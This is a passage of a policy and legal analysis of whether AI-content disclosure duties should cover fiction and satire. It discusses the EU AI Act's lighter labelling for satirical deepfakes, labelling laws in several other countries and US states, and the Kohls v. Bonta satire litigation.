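# Should disclosure duties for AI-generated content cover fiction and satire?

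## What a disclosure duty is, and why fiction and satire are a hard case

A disclosure duty is a legal or platform rule that requires someone to reveal that artificial intelligence made or altered a piece of content. New Mexico has had such a rule for AI-made political media since May 2024. The European Union's rule, part of its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Some social media companies have also written their own rules. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and "manipulation at scale".

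*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a paper on European labelling law, describes labelling as a compromise in which lawmakers leave synthetic media legal but require certain people to disclose that they produced it, which preserves free expression and gives the public some protection against deception. Few people would object to this requirement for a fabricated news photograph. The case is harder for novels, films, songs, parody and political satire, because their audiences expect invention. Writers, satirists, record companies and lawmakers disagree about whether the duty should cover such works, and in what form.

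A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. The owner of a comedy account uses an AI video generator to make a realistic clip of a real mayor at the city hall lectern, announcing a tax on umbrellas. The caption makes clear that the clip is a joke, and regular followers know the account posts comedy. A stranger then reposts the clip without the caption, and people who see only that post could think the tax is real.

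### Three questions about one clip

Those people might want to know how the clip was made, whether the mayor really announced the tax, or what kind of work they are watching. Each question needs a different notice, and a fourth method of disclosure is not visible to viewers.

| Notice | What people learn from it | On the umbrella clip |
|---|---|---|
| AI-origin label | AI made or altered the content; nothing about whether it is true | "Made with AI" |
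| Harm label | The content is false or may mislead, however someone made it | "False: the city has announced no such tax" |
| Genre label | The content is satire, parody or fiction, however someone made it | "Satire" |
| Machine-readable mark | Nothing directly: it is a hidden watermark or signed metadata that software can read and people cannot see | No visible wording |

Whether content was made with AI is a separate question from whether it is true. If the mayor's staff used AI to dub a genuine tax announcement into Polish, an AI label would be accurate even though the tax was real. If an impressionist performed the umbrella speech, the tax would still be invented, but there would be no AI to disclose. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* lists hand editing, staging, misleading framing and removal from context alongside AI generation as ways to produce a deceptive political image.

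*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) separates labels about process, which identify content as AI-generated, from labels about harm. Process labels cover a great deal of innocent material, so designers might want to inform viewers without discouraging them from sharing it. Harm labels cover a smaller set of misleading material, which designers want people to believe and share less. One participant quoted in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how to credit AI content in social media feeds, objected to fake images of war with or without a label, so disclosing the use of AI would not address that person's objection.

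Neither aim covers genre, which is the information lost when the stranger removed the caption. The second audience would have learned from the word "satire" that the tax was a joke and why someone had filmed it.

Lawmakers often use one test to decide what a disclosure law covers and then require a notice about something else. The AI Act's duty for pictures and sound applies to deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. New Mexico's law applies to AI-made media that show people doing or saying things they never did or said, without their consent. Both tests concern a false appearance or depiction, but the notice each law requires concerns only origin. According to The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against New Mexico, the state's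 law requires the publisher to declare that AI manipulated or generated the image, video or audio. A satirist who complies tells viewers that AI was used, but not that the work is satire.

Content can be AI-generated to different degrees. A video may have AI subtitles, a corrected voice or a replaced background, or it may show people who do not exist. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a count in which only 9 of 40 platforms explicitly defined AI-generated content or a related concept. A comedian who used AI only to clean up the sound of an impressionist's performance could reasonably be unsure whether a platform required a label.

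### Who has to speak up

A lawmaker can place the duty on the company that makes the tool, on whoever publishes the result, or on the platform that carries it. Under European law, the provider supplies the AI system and the deployer uses it professionally, for example to publish a video. Providers must build machine-readable marks into what their systems produce. Deployers must add a notice that people can see or hear without special tools, and the European Commission says explicitly that they cannot rely on the machine-readable mark instead.

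In the umbrella case, the maker of the video generator is the provider. The owner of the comedy account is a deployer if the account brings in money regularly. Someone who makes deepfakes purely as a private hobby has no labelling duty under the AI Act, even if they post them on social media. The stranger has none either, because they only shared a clip that somebody else generated.

A platform that only transmits other people's clips is also not a deployer. The Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, and many go further under their own rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a case study of social media platforms, found 18 with principles on disclosing and labelling AI content. Thirteen of them also described ways of identifying it themselves. LinkedIn, Pinterest and X were among four that did not ask users to disclose AI content but described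 detecting and labelling it automatically. Platforms tended to punish a missing disclosure more lightly than content that broke their other policies.

The person whose repost misleads people may therefore have no disclosure duty under the AI Act. People who see the repost depend on what survives from the original, perhaps a label that the comedian fixed into the picture or a hidden mark that the platform's software turns into a visible label. Either would show that AI made the clip, but not that it was a joke, unless the comedian had included that too.

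### Why fiction is not lying

Falsehood alone cannot explain why fakes worry people, since novels are full of it. Most philosophers identify fiction by what authors are doing and what they invite audiences to do, rather than by whether the writing is untrue. Kroon and Voltolini (2011) point out in *Fiction*, their survey for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, that if being untrue were enough, a physics textbook with mistakes would count as fiction.

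To lie is, roughly, to assert something you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. In the philosopher John Searle's account, novelists only pretend to assert their stories, with no attempt to deceive. In Gregory Currie's account, a fiction writer intends people to make-believe the content, and to do so because they recognise that intention. Fiction therefore depends on the audience recognising what the writer intends, whereas a lie fails if everyone recognises it as a lie.

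Whether an invented story is fraud depends largely on how it is presented. Janet Cooke, a journalist, made up much of "Jimmy's World," a 1980 article for the *Washington Post*, won a Pulitzer Prize for it and later returned the prize. Novelists also make up stories, but Cooke committed fraud by presenting hers as reporting so that readers would believe it.

Kendall Walton holds that a work is fiction if it functions as a prop in a game of make-believe, whatever its author intended. Critics such as Currie reply that this counts far too much as fiction, including vividly written history. On either view, someone has to declare a work's genre, and someone else can remove the declaration. Searle argued that no feature of a text makes it fiction, and Kroon and Voltolini report that any proposed stylistic marker of fiction can also be found in non-fiction. Nothing in the umbrella clip itself makes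 it fiction either. Software might find traces of AI in its pixels, but the invitation to imagine came from the caption and the account, and the stranger did not save those with the file.

The invitation also does not cover everything around a work. Readers of a detective novel know the detective is invented, but they ordinarily believe the name on the cover. If AI wrote the book and a human takes the credit, readers are deceived about who wrote it. An AI-origin label on a novel can address only that deception. On the umbrella clip, the label helps show whether an event took place, which is the concern behind the deepfake rules. People who argue about "creative work" as a whole tend to confuse these two issues.

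### Why satire is harder

The cover or poster identifies most novels and films as fiction before the story starts. Satire often delays that signal. In its complaint, The Babylon Bee, an American satirical news site, describes satire and parody as convincing an audience that it is looking at a serious rendering of the original, then letting people laugh at their own gullibility. It also cites the US Supreme Court's remark that parody must mimic an original to make its point. On the Bee's description, a moment of false belief is part of the technique. The audience is supposed to catch on within seconds, but some people scroll past too soon or see a copy without the giveaway, and some do mistake satire for news.

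In August 2026 the site posted a mock travel advertisement for New Mexico that contains a passage similar to the umbrella clip. It shows a genuine picture of David K. Thomson, a justice of the state's supreme court who was due to be on the November ballot, followed by an AI-generated video of him on a news broadcast. In the video, he announces that the court rules against the First and Second Amendments and "any other amendment that lets people do things". The joke is hard to miss inside the advertisement, but the Thomson passage lasts about eleven seconds and anyone could cut it out. The resulting clip would show a real judge announcing a ruling on a news set, with only one absurd phrase at the end to warn the viewer.

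Satire is also more likely than most fiction to fall under deepfake rules, because it usually needs a real target. A generated dragon or an invented detective depicts no real person, but a satirist mocking the mayor has to make the mayor recognisable. The result then appears in social media feeds next to genuine footage. *Unspectacular Feed* adds that news publishers have adopted the formats of social media entertainment, which makes illustration, satire and evidence harder to tell apart.

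Satire is also complicated because satirists usually make a serious point. Kroon and Voltolini note that a relentlessly ironic newspaper article is still non-fiction, and that people can pretend to assert things for reasons other than storytelling, such as mimicry. The umbrella clip pretends to report a tax while seriously suggesting that this mayor would tax anything. A harm label reading "False" would be correct about the tax, but some viewers could think it also applied to the criticism, which is an opinion that a fact-checker can't settle.

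### Three candidate answers

One answer is to apply the same duty to all AI-generated content, including fiction and satire. The European Writers' Council, a federation of authors' organisations, has asked for human-readable labels on AI-fabricated products "of all kinds". Its reason, given in a 2025 joint statement with translators' and publishers' groups about AI-made products that resemble books, is fairness and choice for readers. This argument concerns authorship, and the music industry makes a similar one. In July 2026 the trade bodies IFPI and RIAA proposed voluntary "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" labels because, as Dawn's *Music industry organisations call for implementing system to label content* (2026) reports, they believe that fans want to know. New Mexico's election law also treats satire like other content. As both The Babylon Bee and the state's attorney general read the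 statute, satire about candidates needs the same notice as any other covered media, and on a video the notice must stay up throughout. If the law applied to the umbrella clip, a notice about AI would stay on screen for the mayor's whole speech.

The Babylon Bee opposes such a notice on satire, mainly because the label "spoils the joke as it begins". The required words refer to AI, not humour, but the company assumes viewers will infer that the piece is a joke and lose the double-take on which it depends. It refuses to publish with the label. Its lawsuit seeks more than a satire exemption, challenging any government-scripted notice on political speech as an unlawful burden, but its argument about the joke supports the narrower position of exempting creative work. Under such an exemption, the owner of the comedy account would post the clip with the caption and nothing else.

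The EU adopted a middle option, lighter disclosure. People who publish evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfakes must still disclose them, but in a way that does not spoil the work. Much of the creative sector had asked for something close to this. During the negotiations over the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*, the groups accepted that labelling could adapt to the nature of the content but said they "firmly reject broad exceptions". The reasoning is that a deepfake made as a joke can still mislead somebody, so the notice should stay, but its form can be adapted to the work. For the umbrella clip, the comedian would have to put the notice where people will see it without spoiling the joke.

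## How European law treats fictional and satirical deepfakes

The comedian can use the lighter form of disclosure only if the umbrella clip passes a series of legal tests in Article 50 of the AI Act. Three of the article's paragraphs matter for creative work. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, with a separate rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest. Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content.

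The Act is brief on this, so most of the practical detail comes from two other documents. The European Commission's guidelines, approved on 20 July 2026 and available on its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, explain what the law covers. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in June 2026, sets out what a label should look like and where it should go. The guidelines are not binding and the Code is voluntary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court may yet disagree with the Commission.

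### The mayor example that disappeared

The comedian has a labelling duty only if the account counts as professional. The European Commission changed its position on personal use during 2026. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the May 2026 consultation draft denied the personal-use exception to somebody who shares a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise policy. The Commission removed that example from the final guidelines, which list deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media as outside the law's scope.

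A freelance comic who posts the umbrella clip to promote live shows would probably still have to disclose the use of AI, because the exception covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional. The exception spares amateurs a legal burden when they mock local politicians, but it does not protect viewers, since an amateur's clip can fool them just as easily.

### Four tests for a deepfake

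The European Commission breaks the Act's definition of a deepfake into four criteria, and content has to meet all of them. The definition covers only images, audio and video, so a novel cannot be a deepfake.

A deepfake must bear an "appreciable" resemblance to its subject, which the Commission takes to mean a high level of similarity but not necessarily an identical copy. The deployer judges this by how far the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features. A crude cartoon of the mayor might not be similar enough, but the umbrella clip is, because it shows a realistic face at the real city hall lectern.

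The Commission reads the word "existing" in the AI Act's definition of a deepfake broadly. A subject qualifies if it "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because realistic inventions can deceive people too. A generated detective with a convincing human face therefore meets this test, even though no such person has ever lived. Only impossible subjects are excluded, and only if they have no potential to mislead. The Commission's examples are a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, mice arguing about cheese, dragons, and elephants driving cars. Oddly, this means a generated film about a divorce may well need a visible notice, which a film with a cast of dragons does not.

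The criterion "persons, objects, places, entities or events" excludes very little. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" includes scenes that evoke history.

Most of the difficulty for fiction lies in deciding whether content falsely appears authentic or truthful. In the Commission's reading, content is authentic if it is genuinely what it purports to be in its source or the way it was made, including whether real people took part. It is truthful if what it represents is factually correct. Content can create a false appearance even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. The assessment considers how close the resemblance is, what the content conveys, where people will see it, and what they will expect when they do. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deepfake, but photorealism alone is not decisive.

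Cinema audiences expect special effects, so generated backgrounds and ordinary post-production do not usually make a film a deepfake. This changes when AI supplies something that shapes how the audience perceives the film. The Commission's examples are fully AI-generated actors, digital replicas of living or dead actors, de-aging and simulated performances. Similarly, an audiobook can use a cloned voice for a fictional character as long as nobody is deceived about who the narrator is.

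Deployers have to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to reach, not just an average person. That includes children, elderly people and people who know little about AI, and content may count as a deepfake even if it would falsely appear authentic only to them. Deployers do not have to consider what third parties do with the content beyond the audience they can expect. If the comedian put the umbrella clip on a subscribers-only page, the relevant audience would be subscribers who know the act, and the clip might not be a deepfake. On a public feed, many people have never heard of the account. The Commission's list of deepfakes includes a generated video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech to an audience, which is close to the umbrella clip. The caption probably does not stop the clip from counting as a deepfake.

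### How can a deepfake be evident satire?

This last criterion fits awkwardly with the lighter rule for deepfakes that form part of "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works. If the setting makes it clear to everybody that a scene is a joke, the scene does not falsely appear truthful, so it may not be a deepfake and may need no notice. A scene that fools a foreseeable part of the audience is a deepfake, but the joke was hardly evident to those people. Read strictly, the two tests leave few works that the lighter rule could cover.

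Films fit in that space because viewers can know that a story is invented and still believe, wrongly, that the actor gave the performance. Satire is harder to fit. The European Commission's example of a satirical deepfake is an AI-altered image that places a real politician in a scene clearly meant to criticise his policies with humour. The best way to reconcile this example with the definition is probably that people may mistake the image for a real photograph of the politician while still seeing that whoever posted it is making fun of him. This explanation is harder to apply to deadpan satire, which imitates both the look and the serious tone of the real thing.

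The Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humorous techniques such as irony, sarcasm, mockery and pastiche. It defines fictional works as cultural works that involve people, things or events "in an imaginary, but verisimilitude setting", meaning one that is invented but lifelike. A prank with no critical purpose would not count as satire, but it might still count as a creative work, since that category requires only creative choices.

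Belonging to a category is not enough, because the people who see the work must also be able to tell. The Commission wants this interpreted strictly and excludes anything whose nature is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience". It gives three factors to weigh, and the umbrella clip scores differently on each:

| Factor | What counts | The umbrella clip |
|---|---|---|
| Format and style | Features typical of the category, such as irony or exaggeration | Weak: a tax on umbrellas is only mildly absurd, and the mayor delivers it with a straight face |
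| Context | Whether people associate the platform or place with satire or fiction | Strong on the comedy account with its caption, absent from the repost |
| Audience expectations | What people expect when they see it, as with a film or game | Strong among followers, weak among strangers scrolling past |

The comedian has a decent but uncertain case for lighter disclosure on the original post. The Commission leaves the assessment to the deployer, case by case, so the comedian bears the risk of getting it wrong. Satirists whose mimicry is most convincing are the most likely to lose the lighter treatment. A clip in which the mayor bans rain is plainly a joke and qualifies for it, while a realistic parody of a budget speech is more ambiguous and may have to carry the ordinary label. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, because the parody is more likely to fool people. It also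 means the law gives the least leeway to the kind of satire The Babylon Bee describes, where the audience believes for a moment and then catches itself.

The Commission's examples suggest that whether a deepfake qualifies for lighter disclosure often depends on context. Films with de-aged actors or replicas of dead ones qualify when shown in a cinema or on a streaming service. AI-generated music that resembles the style of existing artists and game imagery that simulates real people also qualify. A generated video of realistic Holocaust scenes on a public social media platform does not qualify. The Commission gives no reasons, but the likely ones are that the events were real, the images look like archive footage, and a social media feed does not signal fiction. A feature film could contain similar scenes and still qualify. Generated pictures of celebrities doing things they never did also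 do not qualify if they have no fictional or satirical purpose.

### When satire also informs

The European Commission says that when a work is partly informative, its informative character "should always prevail" and the ordinary label applies. A documentary about a mayor that mixed reporting with AI-generated scenes would need that label, however artistic the scenes were.

The rule is harder to apply to satire, which usually makes a serious point. The guidelines do not define "informative" for deepfakes. Under the separate rule on AI-written text, the Commission treats a text as informing the public if it is meant to communicate "knowledge, opinions or facts", but the guidelines do not extend that definition to video. If a national authority did, nearly all political satire would count as informative because it communicates an opinion, and the lighter rule would protect very little of it.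 The mocking scene with the politician suggests a narrower meaning, since it expresses a view on policy and the Commission still accepts it as satire. The sensible line is between works that report facts and works that pass judgement on them, but the Commission has not drawn it, which leaves satirists worse off.

The lighter rule applies only to deepfakes, so it does not cover written satire. AI-generated or AI-manipulated text needs a notice when someone publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission says explicitly that this requirement does not apply to AI-written fantasy novels, but it gives no example of an AI-written mock news story. A mock news story about the umbrella tax concerns politics and expresses an opinion, so its publisher could not be sure that it was exempt.

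The disclosure duty does not apply if a person properly reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission treats fact-checking as a minimum part of that review, which is a strange requirement for a story that is deliberately false. Still, an editor who checks that readers can recognise the invented parts as invented would seem to be serving the rule's purpose.

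### What the lighter notice looks like

Artistic, creative, satirical and fictional works are not exempt from the disclosure duty. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that only the manner of disclosure changes. *EU AI Content Labelling Rules Take Effect* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, wrongly described "exemptions" for these works.

Commitment 3 of the European Commission's Code turns that into instructions. The label itself is the same as for any other deepfake, with the capital letters "AI" as its main visual element. Sound needs a short spoken disclaimer or another audible signal where no visual label is possible. Placement is where the two regimes differ:

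| | Ordinary deepfake | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the picture, or in an overlay that appears to be on it | May sit outside the frame, next to the video, image or audio |
| Timing | At the start of a video, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals | By first exposure; the examples include accompanying notes, a description and "beginning/ end credits" |
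| Duration | Long enough for people to notice it in normal conditions; the Code encourages showing it throughout | Long enough for people to notice it easily in normal conditions |

Cinemas, galleries and festivals can put the notice on a ticket or leaflet, or at the point of entry or sale, and disc publishers can print it on the packaging. Online, people must be able to see it without clicking or doing anything else. An icon directly beneath the video player would be enough for the umbrella clip.

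The Commission also offers free, optional icons, with one version for fully generated content ("AI" with "GENERATED"), one for altered content ("AI" with "MODIFIED") and a basic version. In user tests across several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with words significantly better than those without. None of the icons indicates genre. According to the Code, the disclosure concerns artificial origin and is not meant to tell people whether content is trustworthy.

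But the comedian qualifies for lighter disclosure only if the caption, the account's name or an obvious exaggeration signals the clip's genre. The law does not require anyone to keep those signals attached to the clip.

### The label that stays behind

A label outside the video frame doesn't interfere with the joke, but it is easy to lose. Suppose the comedian puts the icon beneath the player, as the Code allows, and the stranger downloads the video and uploads it again. The caption is lost, as before, and so is the AI-origin label, because it was on the original page rather than in the video file.

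The European Commission's Code calls for repeated labels in ordinary deepfake videos partly to allow for "downstream use (e.g., screenshots and clipped fragments)". Those placement rules do not apply to satire and fiction. Clipping does the most damage there because it can turn a joke into a false report, whereas a fake news video was already false before anyone clipped it.

Other provisions partly address this problem. The European Commission interprets first exposure as applying separately to each new person who sees the content, and it expects deployers in complex distribution chains to take proportionate steps so that the label reaches the foreseeable audience. A broadcaster can write this into a contract with a streaming service, but a comedian cannot make a contract with everyone who might share the content. The Code encourages its signatories to work with platforms to keep the label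 on content, including satire, but this is voluntary.

Platforms may do more under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services in the EU. It requires very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and it lists prominent marking of convincing fakes as one way to do so. That provision applies whatever technology someone used, so it could cover an impressionist's performance as well as a generated one. But marking is only one of several measures a platform can choose, and the provision gives someone viewing a stranger's post no right to a label.

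A satirist can choose to avoid the problem by placing a small icon in a corner of the picture. The lighter disclosure rules permit this, and the Code lets the icon vary in size and style as long as people can recognise it. Whether such an icon spoils the umbrella joke is an empirical question. The Commission assumes that a label inside the frame can make a work less enjoyable, but gives no evidence of how often it does.

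### End credits and first exposure

Article 50(5) requires disclosure at first exposure at the latest. Commitment 3 of the European Commission's Code repeats that requirement, but the same sentence gives "beginning/ end credits" as an example of how to meet it. If a two-hour film discloses only in its closing credits that AI was used to de-age its star, viewers learn this two hours late.

The European Commission's guidelines reduce the contradiction but do not remove it. They interpret first exposure as any moment when a person is reasonably likely both to see the content and to perceive the disclosure, "taking into account the specificities" of creative works. This definition is broad enough to include closing credits. The May draft appeared stricter. *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act*, a commentary on that draft by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reported that a label only at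 the end of an interaction was not sufficient. A court could still decide that the Act's wording does not allow a late notice.

A late label does little harm in a feature film. The audience already knows that the story is invented, so the label corrects a belief about how the film-makers produced a performance, and few people will act on that belief before the label appears. Paying customers who object to synthetic actors have a better complaint, because they find out after buying the ticket, but the Code also allows a notice at the point of sale, which a distributor could use.

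A closing label works less well in a short clip in a feed, because many viewers leave before the last seconds, and they are also the most likely to miss the joke. The Code addresses this implicitly by requiring that the label be easy to notice "under normal viewing or exposure conditions" and that its placement suit the type of work and its context. Scrolling past is normal on social media, so a closing card on the umbrella clip should fail both requirements. The end-credits example is safe only if regulators limit it to works that people normally watch to the end.

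Satirists might well prefer the closing card. The Babylon Bee complained that New Mexico's notice spoils the joke as it begins, and a label after the punchline would avoid that. But the law would then rely on viewers to wait for the correction. For short clips, the text of Article 50(5) favours the viewer's interest over the satirist's.

### The hidden mark has no exception for fiction

A file shared without its visible label can still carry the machine-readable mark. The provider must add this mark whether or not the output is a deepfake. The European Commission lists three exceptions, none of them for art, satire or fiction: AI that only assists with standard editing, such as correcting grammar or removing noise; AI that does not substantially alter the material or its meaning; and uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime.

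Two narrower allowances will matter to studios. Material that stays inside a closed production process for a film, animation or game does not need a mark, but the final output does. Imagery that a game generates live, and that nobody records or stores, may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and players know AI is producing it. Both allowances depend on how people make and use the material, not its genre.

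The flying sphinx therefore gets a mark although it needs no visible label, and so does the AI-written fantasy novel. Under the European Commission's Code, images, audio and video that may circulate online currently need both signed metadata recording that AI was involved and an imperceptible watermark within the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) needs no mark. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. Risto Uuk reported this in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) and added that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse, a likely worry for novelists who draft with such tools.

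Marks interfere with creative work far less than labels do. Nobody sees or hears them, so they cannot spoil a joke. The Commission interprets the marking duty as covering how content was made, not who made it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. An anonymous satirist should therefore be able to comply without risking identification.

On its own, a hidden mark helps only people who check for it. For these marks, the Commission defines first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content uses a detection tool. A person who believes in the umbrella tax has no reason to do that. The mark protects ordinary viewers only when a platform reads it and shows them a notice. The later section on labelling at scale covers how reliably platforms do this.

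### Dates, fines and enforcement so far

The duties on deployers began on 2 August 2026 with no transition period. Deepfakes generated before that date, including a satirist's older work, need no label. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. During those four months, the comedian could have had to put a visible label on a clip made with a tool that did not yet have to mark its output. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a separate ban took effect on 2 December, covering AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Labelling such an image or calling it satire does not make it lawful.

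Breaking the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever is lower. If the comedy account is a small business with a turnover of €200,000, the most it could be fined is €6,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. Even so, a fine of €6,000 could frighten a solo performer who honestly misjudged whether a joke was "evident".

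Signing the Code lowers the risk, because signatories can point to its measures as proof of compliance, while everyone else must show that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, 219 of them the section for deployers (European Commission, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the section for providers, so the makers of many popular tools have committed to marking. The deployers who signed include advertising agencies, news sites, consultancies and insurers, but no major film studio or streaming service, so those with the most interest in how Commitment 3 works have mostly not signed up to it.

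National market surveillance authorities would handle a case against the comedian, and anyone who thinks the clip breaks the rules can complain to them. The EU's AI Office has a role mainly where one company supplies both the underlying model and the system. Just before the rules began, the EU introduced a new team in Brussels to regulate AI companies, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report. No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 50 by early December 2026. The Commission's examples don't include a deadpan speech by a mayor, and until an authority announces a case or fine, they are satirists' only guide to what "evidently" means.

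## Labelling laws outside Europe and the free-speech challenge

Since September 2025, China, South Korea, India, New York and California have brought AI labelling rules into force. None of these rules explicitly exempts satire, and only South Korea has anything close to the EU's lighter disclosure. Several American states have also passed laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, and satirists have challenged them in court. Federal judges have ruled against such laws in three states, and their opinions contain the most developed case so far against requiring satirists to include a notice.

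### Creative work under five other laws

China's rules are the broadest. The Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and according to Mondaq's *China Requires Labelling of Contents Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, anything AI generates must be properly labelled. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that people who post such content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The rules make no exception for fiction or satire. A user can ask an AI provider for output without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. A film studio can therefore work with footage that has no visible label, but it must declare the AI-generated content when it posts the film.

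On this wording, the stranger who reposted the umbrella clip would probably have to declare it too, because the duty attaches to publishing synthetic content. The EU has no equivalent duty. Chinese platforms do not have to run detection software, though. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises an account by Yu, an official at the internet regulator, in which platforms combine users' declarations with their own identification of AI content. Yu also credits the rules with leaving less room for disinformation, but this is the regulator's assessment of its own work. The label is a minor worry for political satirists in China, since the authorities can order platforms to remove the whole video.

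India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The term means audio and visual material that looks real and shows a person or event in a way people would probably mistake for genuine, which leaves out text and most cartoons. The rules also exclude routine editing and good-faith work on documents and teaching materials, but they have no exemption for films, parody or satire. Large social media platforms must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and display a prominent label. The final rules omit an earlier draft's requirement that the label fill at least a tenth of the picture.

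Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell people when realistic sound, images or video come from AI. If the output is all or part of an artistic or creative work, the business may give the notice in a form that does not interfere with exhibiting or enjoying it. The text does not mention satire, so someone relying on this rule for a joke would have to argue that the joke is a creative work. Comedians would probably never need to make that argument, because the Act regulates companies that develop AI or offer AI services, and a comedian or film director who only uses such a tool has no duty under it. South Korea's election law is much stricter and bans realistic campaign deepfakes outright in the 90 days before a vote.

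California's AI Transparency Act began to apply in August 2026 to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, audio and video that people make with their systems and offer users the option of a visible one. The Act does not apply to services that offer only games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences that users did not make.

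New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, applies only to advertisements. An advertiser who knowingly uses an AI-generated performer must disclose it conspicuously or face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the work in the same way, but it does not exempt satirical commercials for ordinary products.

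| Law | Who must act | Fiction and satire | The umbrella clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling Measures | AI providers, platforms and people who post | Covered, with no exception | The comedian must declare and label it |
| India, amended IT rules | AI tools, platforms and people who post on large platforms | Covered if realistic | The comedian must declare it and the platform must label it |
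| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Lighter notice for artistic and creative works; satire not named | The tool's maker must give notice |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers of large AI systems | Hidden mark required; entertainment-only services exempt | Hidden mark, and a visible label if the comedian wants one |
| New York, synthetic performers | Advertisers | Advertisements for films, games and similar works exempt | Outside the law: the clip sells nothing and shows a recognisable real person |

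California and New York avoid deciding what counts as satire. California makes the visible label optional, while New York regulates only advertising and exempts advertisements for certain kinds of product, such as films. A regulator can tell far more easily whether something is an advertisement for a film than whether a joke is evident.

### The Harris parody

California's election law gave satirists no such choice. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", uploaded a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to X and YouTube. Harris was then vice president and a presidential candidate, and Kohls had used AI to imitate her voice calling herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted the video on X without saying it was a parody, and his post drew over 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement should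 be illegal. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued that day.

One of the bills, AB 2839, prohibited people from knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic but false election media that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. It applied from 120 days before an election, and anyone who received the material could sue. Such media was lawful as satire or parody only if it carried a disclaimer saying it had been manipulated for that purpose. On a video, the disclaimer had to appear for the full duration, in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video.

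In October 2024, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the law (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Under its size rule, the notice would have covered the entire frame of Kohls's video, and Mendez found that a notice that large "drowns out" the satirist's message. But he also wrote that labelling requirements could be upheld if lawmakers tailored them narrowly enough. He left only the audio rule in force. It required a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes, which he thought reasonable on its face.

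Less than a year later, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down that rule along with the rest of the statute, ruling for Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a third satirist. California had offered to drop the font-size rule and keep the rest of the satire disclaimer, but Mendez refused. He reasoned that requiring labels only on satire would miss fakes meant to deceive, which were arguably more harmful. The state had given no reason to label satire more than other misleading media.

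The order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement of the law. Another satirist could cite the ruling but would need a separate order, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running case history by Kohls's lawyers, reports that their side's March 2026 brief argued about AB 2655, the other bill that Newsom signed. That bill would have made large platforms block deceptive content about candidates, and Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and its decision may not affect the satire disclaimer.

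### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

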